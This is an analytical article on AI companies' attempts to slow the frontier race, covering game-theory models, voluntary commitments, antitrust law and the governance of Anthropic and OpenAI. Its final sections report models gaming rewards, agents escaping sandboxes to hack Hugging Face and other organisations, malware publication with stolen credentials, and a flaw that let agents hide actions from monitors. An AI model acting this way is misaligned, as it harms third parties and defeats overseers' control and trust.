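When companies can learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But companies also lose less by waiting. This can ruin an agreement to stop on the same day, because each company is tempted to let the day pass and check that the other has stopped.

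In the same example, suppose each company sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes four years on average to arrive, an agreement to stop together can hold, although they might still race forever. If it takes one year, they always race forever. If it takes six months, stopping first is sometimes worthwhile, so disaster is no longer certain.

More trust helps much more than faster news. When news takes a month to arrive, the chance that two willing companies race forever could be as high as 40% if each thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing. If each thinks there is a 50% chance, the chance that they race forever falls to at most 0.3%. But if one company is actually unwilling, the race continues and the disaster still happens.

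Real companies can restart after a pause, a possibility that Fudenberg and Koh leave for future work. A company gives up less by trying a pause it can reverse, but its rivals have to keep checking that it hasn't resumed work. Their model also assumes that both companies agree about the size of the risk. A company that thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger may refuse to stop even if it trusts the rival completely.

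### What companies have promised together

AI companies have made several joint commitments, but none sets a common limit on speed.

| Commitment | What it asks of companies | Who checks | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models before major releases, protect unreleased weights, publish reports and share information about risks | Nobody named | No penalty named |
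| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and don't develop or release a model whose risks they can't keep within its limits | Mainly the companies | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Share information about threats and support safety research | The members | No published penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor, and an official chosen by the president | No legal penalty |

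The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* apply only to models more powerful than the best one each company had when it signed. The promise to test models covers major public releases, so a company could keep a dangerous model for its own use without breaking the promise. Companies also promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum the same month.

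The forum, an industry non-profit, had added Amazon and Meta as members by 2025. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and its members have agreed to share information. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) notes that few details of this agreement are public. He thinks companies could do more by working together directly, for example by sharing computing power for safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried one form of direct collaboration in 2025, when they tested each other's models.

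The Seoul commitments are the only ones in the table that could require a company to stop developing a model. But each company sets its own risk limit, so a company under pressure could raise it. The 2026 accord relies more on outsiders, but Gan expects that audits won't slow the race without a speed limit. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

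Companies have kept these promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have better security than their scores suggest, since they have good reasons to keep the details secret. But then their rivals can't tell whether they have kept their promise.

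The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to publish one by February 2025. Mistral signed but missed the deadline, and the worst consequence it faced was a bad grade from a non-profit. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" AI. They worried that AI systems could design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them "don't want a pause".

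Company leaders became more outspoken in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" for anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower development rather than a halt. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day.

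Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, they would have continuing access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much as its employees do. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear whether evaluators now have this access at either company.

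Evaluators embedded in a company could make a slowdown much easier to verify, because they would see a new training run long before the public saw the model. Rivals would benefit only if the evaluators could tell them whether the company was keeping its promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even sharing this information could backfire if the companies trusted each other very little.

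OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which cites Bloomberg. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not agreeing to slow down, which would be much riskier under competition law.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act bans American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three bakers agree to bake less bread so they can charge more, they break the law. A court might treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly the same way, because it would delay products that customers want.

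Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about dangers from coordinating business decisions. The table applies this distinction to the main forms of cooperation.

| Form of cooperation | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own choice | Allowed |
| Companies share information about attacks, vulnerabilities and accidents | Probably allowed |
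| Companies test each other's models for dangers | Probably allowed if they keep commercial plans private |
| Companies set common safety standards | Depends on whether the standards shut out competitors |
| Companies agree on release dates, training budgets or the pace of development | Risky, even if the purpose is safety |

Officials have a precedent for guidance on the safer forms of cooperation. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they didn't discuss matters such as prices and business plans. The Justice Department is considering similar guidance for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern.

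Companies have less guidance on cooperating with competitors than they used to. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024, and antitrust agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

New guidance wouldn't stop customers from suing, and a customer who wins can collect three times the loss. If a slowdown cost Anthropic's customers 5% of the $81 billion a year they were spending in October, the tripled damages could reach about $12 billion for each year it lasted. By 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were facing a lawsuit that accused them of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since companies can legally reach the same decision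 separately.

### Should the law protect safety agreements?

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption from competition law that would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from them. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had got the exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December. The exemption would help companies share safety work but wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down.

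*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, thinks companies can already cooperate on genuine safety work without an exemption. OpenAI says its current talks don't require one.

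The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits antitrust damages to the actual loss if companies notify the government of a joint research project. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements to slow down.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has suggested special treatment for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That might help small developers, but a joint project by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies whose cooperation matters most, would be far over the limit. Menlo estimates that the three together received 88% of business spending on AI models in 2025.

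### Could safety cooperation hide a cartel?

Suppose three companies each train a new model every six months, at $20 billion per model. If they agree to train one a year instead, each saves $20 billion a year. Customers also have fewer new models to switch to, so the companies can keep prices higher. They would have a good reason to agree to this even if AI were perfectly safe.

An agreement that raises companies' profits would give them more to lose in a disaster, so it might make them more careful even if their motives are selfish. But in Gan's model, a slowdown helps only if researchers learn something in the extra time. An agreement that saves money on training without funding more safety research could therefore leave customers worse off without making anyone safer.

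It is hard to allow safety agreements without also helping cartels, because both need ways to catch members who cheat. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that cartels struggle when members can secretly cut prices. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to detect secret training runs. If they did this by exchanging detailed plans, they could also use the plans to avoid competing with each other.

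Common safety standards can also exclude competitors. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a testing threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Its example is Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure that gave members exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic, which runs the programme, may have a good safety reason to restrict such a model, but the restriction also gives members an advantage over other companies.

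Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they still propose a way to organise safety talks. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also asked whether Amodei's proposed waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Mondaq recommends that companies define any cooperation narrowly, keep sensitive business information out of it and continue to make their own commercial decisions. An independent body could check each company's training runs and tell the others only whether it had stayed within the agreed limit. The agreement could expire after a fixed period unless regulators renewed it, and smaller developers could have a say in its rules. These safeguards would make a cartel harder to run, but regulators would still have to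 judge whether the danger justified the limit.

A law could avoid much of this problem, because companies that obey a common rule don't need an agreement with each other. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup doesn't mention a limit on the speed of AI development. If Congress added one but China's government didn't adopt a similar rule, Chinese developers wouldn't have to slow down, and Amodei would still face the problem he described at Davos.

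## Can a company's legal structure protect safety from its shareholders?

Until a law limits every developer at once, a company's caution depends on who runs it and who can replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual legal structures to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety. Such a structure might let a cautious manager resist investors. It might also force a careless manager to slow down, though that is much harder to achieve.

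### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation can make a profit, but its charter must also name a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a lawyers' account of Anthropic's design, explains that this structure allows the board to pursue all three.

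Delaware's law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Suppose Anthropic could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a new model now, but its testers want two more months. The directors could wait because the model might hurt people, or release it because it might help cure diseases. The law protects either decision if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest and don't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's shares doesn't count as a conflict by itself, so a director with a fortune in Anthropic stock could vote on the delay.

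Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Someone harmed by a Claude model might be able to sue the company for damages, but not its directors for neglecting humanity's interests. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million of shares, or about 15,900 Anthropic shares at the December price. Listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors, whether they want more caution or less.

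The directors of an ordinary company can be careful too, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and a board could justify a delay by arguing that an accident would hurt the company. The public benefit form matters most when caution clearly costs shareholders money and mainly protects other people. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

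Companies can also give up public benefit corporation status fairly easily. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only board approval and an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes to do so, unless its charter requires more. Musk's xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025, when Musk was already suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public mission.

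### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has added other protections to the public benefit form. It has five classes of shares, which Financial Express describes from the revised prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
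| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with a few legal exceptions | Yes |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how it casts its 50.1% of the vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warns other shareholders that they can't change the outcome of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders keep this control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times.

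The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They can appoint four of the company's seven directors, while the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic gave the trust these powers in stages. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answers "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

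One reason for doubt is that the trust may not fully control a fourth board seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news agency report, says the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates the seventh. But a board committee must agree before anyone can appoint or remove the seventh, and the founders are likely to control that committee. If this is right, a dispute could leave three directors on each side and a seventh who was acceptable to both. The trust could stop the founders from putting an ally in that seat, but it couldn't be sure of getting its own ally appointed.

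The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. The trustees don't manage the company, so to delay a model they would need to learn about the danger, agree that it was serious and act through the board before the release.

It is unclear how well the people in these positions could judge a dangerous model. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, has a background in global health. Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan runs a company that must test its drugs before selling them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance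 rather than AI safety.

The trust will matter more when the founders' control ends. The other directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor who bought most of the voting shares would need years to replace them all. This would help protect Anthropic from a hostile takeover, but also make it harder for shareholders to remove directors who were careless about safety.

### Could the founders and employees override the trust?

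A trust that nobody could remove might do a lot of damage if its trustees chose badly. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) compare the guardians of AI companies' missions with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let those directors protect the company's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

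Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund investments worth almost $1 billion, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though the dispute may not explain the whole fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the directors had helped cause the result they were trying to prevent.

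Fried preferred Anthropic's trust because investors could get rid of it. Under the rules before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust without the trustees' consent. He expected trustees to use their power moderately so that investors wouldn't remove them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the same feature. Trustees who give way whenever investors strongly object could still win small arguments, but they would have the least power when a delay would cost investors the most money.

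The listing gave the founders more power over the trust's survival. Dissolving the trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors can no longer do it alone, and any one founder can block it.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the founders and employees could still "ally against the trustee" if the trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for a few months of extra tests. Employees' Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters, may give them a say in such a vote. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

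Founders and employees would have a strong financial reason to do so. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion and the employees together nearly $12 billion, based on NPR's estimates of their holdings, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces how much they would personally lose, but they may still think it important to have those billions to spend on good causes.

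On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei responded to such concerns by promising that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He said it would not bend to "either business nor political pressure". He also argued that the money from the listing made it easier to do the right thing, which is plausible because a company with plenty of cash can survive a delay. But the promise depends on the founders, and the trust exists partly in case they change their minds.

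The promise may also be narrower than it seems. Mowshowitz understands the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the wider race unless the whole industry does. On that reading, Anthropic could delay a model it considered unsafe and still race to build the next one.

A formal vote to dissolve the trust is unlikely because all seven founders would have to agree, but they could resist the trust in other ways. They could refuse to accept its choice for the seventh director. They could also threaten to resign and take many of the employees with them, a tactic that has already defeated one AI company's board.

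### What happened when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and limited how much investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

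On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. No shareholder had the right to overrule the board, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. Yet Altman was back as chief executive five days later, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him kept a seat.

The board controlled OpenAI but couldn't stop the employees who made it valuable from leaving. Nearly all of the 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and California doesn't let employers stop their staff from joining a competitor. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so it might have continued much of the work without the board. The directors could have kept Altman out, but the company might then have lost almost all its staff.

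Money was part of the reason. Many employees owned a stake in OpenAI and hoped to sell some of it in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. The dismissal put that deal in doubt. But some employees probably also trusted Altman, wanted to keep their colleagues or objected to a decision the board had barely explained. It's impossible to tell from this episode how many would have threatened to leave if they had no stake.

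The attempt to remove Altman is also an imperfect test of whether a board can delay a dangerous model. The directors publicly complained that Altman had not been candid with them, and safety was reportedly only part of their concern. A board that could point to a specific danger might keep more of its employees' support. Still, it is hard to dismiss Fried's criticism to Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while directors and leading researchers who cared about safety left.

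Worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. Unlike OpenAI's old board, Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders, so they should be less likely to surprise them. But Anthropic still has the weakness that defeated OpenAI's board, because its 5,300 employees could leave and no trust can order them to stay.

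Later founders seem to have taken a different lesson from the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, left to start Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Gioino reports that neither founder gave outside guardians the power to override investors.

### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. It changed the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limit on investors' profits, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director of the company.

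The attorneys general attached conditions that go further than public benefit law. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a model worth an extra $5 billion, Anthropic's directors could weigh the money against the danger, while OpenAI's would have to ignore the money.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand extra safeguards or stop a release. This power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust, because the committee doesn't need to replace anyone first. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's when the restructuring took effect.

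Nearly all of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so as foundation directors they might have to stop a model they had approved as company directors. Fried says Altman selected the current board and that its members are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were. The foundation also pays for its charitable work with its stake in OpenAI, which is probably worth more than $200 billion, so even a director who owns no shares might hesitate to delay a profitable model.

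The attorneys general are the most independent check, because they don't own shares and the company can't dismiss them. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises, but they have many other responsibilities and few experts who could tell whether a model is dangerous. They could also agree to weaker conditions, and Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the agreement to make a future share sale easier.

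OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. That looks bad for a company that says its mission guides every safety decision, but Fried thinks it won't matter much because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security.

Musk, who helped found and finance OpenAI, sued to hold it to its original mission. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the restructuring while his case continued, and on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him. The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place but didn't test the safety committee's veto, which could matter far more if the committee ever used it against the company's wishes.

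### When the founders have the votes

Google, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation above them. Their founders keep control through shares that carry extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, groups Anthropic's shares with these and also compares them with those of the New York Times. At the Times, a family trust elects about 70% of the board, partly to protect the newspaper's journalism from investors.

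The table compares who could delay a profitable model at each company.

| Company | Who could delay it | Who could remove them | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei or the board | The board can dismiss Amodei, and the trust can replace the directors it elects | Amodei could lose part of his fortune; the trustees have no financial stake |
| OpenAI | Altman, the board or the foundation's safety committee | The board can dismiss Altman, and the foundation can replace the board | Altman could lose his job, but received no shares in the 2025 restructuring; the foundation could lose money for its charitable work |
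| Google DeepMind | Hassabis or Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin have the votes to elect | Managers could lose their jobs and part of their pay in shares; most of Alphabet's value comes from other businesses |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, unless he votes for it | Part of a fortune that is mostly in Meta shares |
| SpaceX | Musk | Probably nobody without his agreement | Part of his fortune, and his lead in the race |

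Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He could hold back a dangerous model for a year, or release it, even if every other shareholder objected. Founder control therefore protects safety from shareholders only if the founder is cautious.

Shareholders sometimes want more safety than the founder does. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, shareholder activists had tried for years to raise those issues at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had resisted. Investors with more power might have made Meta act sooner. They could do the same at AI companies, especially if they are pension funds, because a disaster would hurt their other investments too.

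Google DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give the laboratory more independence, partly because they didn't think one company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. Hassabis can still argue for a delay, but if Alphabet's management disagrees, he has no separate board or trust to support him.

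Musk faces even fewer formal limits at SpaceX. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in him, with Anthropic's, which spreads power among seven founders. Four of them have to agree before they can use their special share, so one founder's change of mind matters less than Musk's would. But the seven have worked together for years and have similar fortunes at stake, so they may not disagree on the most important decisions.

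According to an essay on the legal site LexBlog, a company's leaders matter more than its legal structure. The essay compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to demands from the US Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic visibly resisted and OpenAI did not, although OpenAI had the more elaborate structure. The essay attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". One dispute can't settle the question, and OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely disagreed with Anthropic about what the government should be allowed to do.

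The essay also suggests that a legal structure can make failure visible even if it can't prevent it. Anthropic would need a shareholder vote to dissolve its trust, and OpenAI would have to persuade two attorneys general to change its safety conditions. Employees, customers and governments could notice either step and respond. But Zuckerberg could decide to release a dangerous model without changing any rule, and outsiders might not learn that anyone had objected.

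## What have the companies done when safety cost them time or revenue?

A company's rules matter less than what it does when a delay would be expensive. A handful of such decisions are public, most of them from 2026. In some cases the company gave up computing power or weeks of training, and in others it abandoned a promise instead.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team doing that research in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to the promised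 fifth.

Competition was intense at the time. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o model on 13 May, the day before both Google's annual developer conference and Sutskever's announcement that he was leaving. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it didn't publish how much computing power the team used. OpenAI had also given itself four years to keep the promise, so nobody could have proved a breach while the team existed.

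### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy on 24 February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, which let outsiders read its reasoning, but it still decides for itself whether to pause.

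There is a reasonable argument for the change. In Gan's model, if one company acts alone and almost stops its capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls by only 18 percentage points. But that is still a large reduction. The exception is also very wide, because leads have recently been so small that Anthropic could nearly always argue that its own didn't allow for a pause.

OpenAI already had a similar exception. Since April 2025 its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, has let it relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was doing so.

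Anthropic still took precautions after dropping the promise. That same February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success, but the model had begun to earn rewards without doing the work. One sign was that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one.

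By spring Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, found faults in more than 10%, and returned those to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work. Around the same time, Gizmodo reports, Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of the danger to cybersecurity. By the end of August the public could use Claude Fable 5, which has cyber safeguards, while selected partners had access to Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

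Anthropic took these steps before it knew that its models had broken into anyone's systems, so the steps are better evidence of foresight than anything it did later in the year. They don't seem to have hurt the business much, since its revenue and valuation both rose steeply that spring. The 150 engineers equal about 3% of its workforce when it went public.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

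In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test when they escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* cites reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI slowed down only after the harm had happened.

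OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the rest one job at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

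Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs and work on customers' products, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. Researchers were clearly still working, but the count treats small and huge experiments alike, so it doesn't prove that the pause caused no disruption.

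OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. At its autumn revenue, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The ongoing expense could be much larger, because OpenAI now automatically monitors its models' reasoning and actions, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

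OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model not involved in the attack, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy. It said so on 7 August and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. It still released the model within days because it judged the new safeguards sufficient, but it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

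The evidence for that judgment came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one test, based on the hardest tasks from the July exercise, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. METR and Redwood's earlier investigation of the July attack was a good outside check on what went wrong, but not on whether the repairs were good enough for a release.

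### What Anthropic was doing meanwhile

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

Anthropic had stopped some of its own work. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a partner's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. It also suspended its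 riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

The public learned of these pauses only on 31 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So some of Anthropic's training was probably suspended on the day it said no pause was necessary. The statement was compatible with the suspension, because Anthropic had suspended particular tasks rather than the training of a whole model, but it would have given the wrong impression to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

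By the end of August, outside and internal cyber tests and most of the training were running again, though Anthropic was still holding back some high-risk tasks. Suspending tests prevents another accident during a test, but it also delays the discovery of dangerous behaviour, because testing is itself safety work. Suspending tests probably costs a company less than suspending training.

Anthropic later had to correct its account. Its search of about 141,000 test records had missed some incidents, including a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A second search of roughly 481 million records found nothing worse. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. When researchers reran the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 usually continued and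 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### A second pause and a cancelled model

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, this time for 11 days, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause after cases involving US government websites had become public, so the model's internet access may not have been the only reason for it.

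During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, cut off internet access and restarted training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks rivals might have believed that training was still paused.

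Outsiders could check some of this. The day before, METR and Redwood had described several weaknesses they found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

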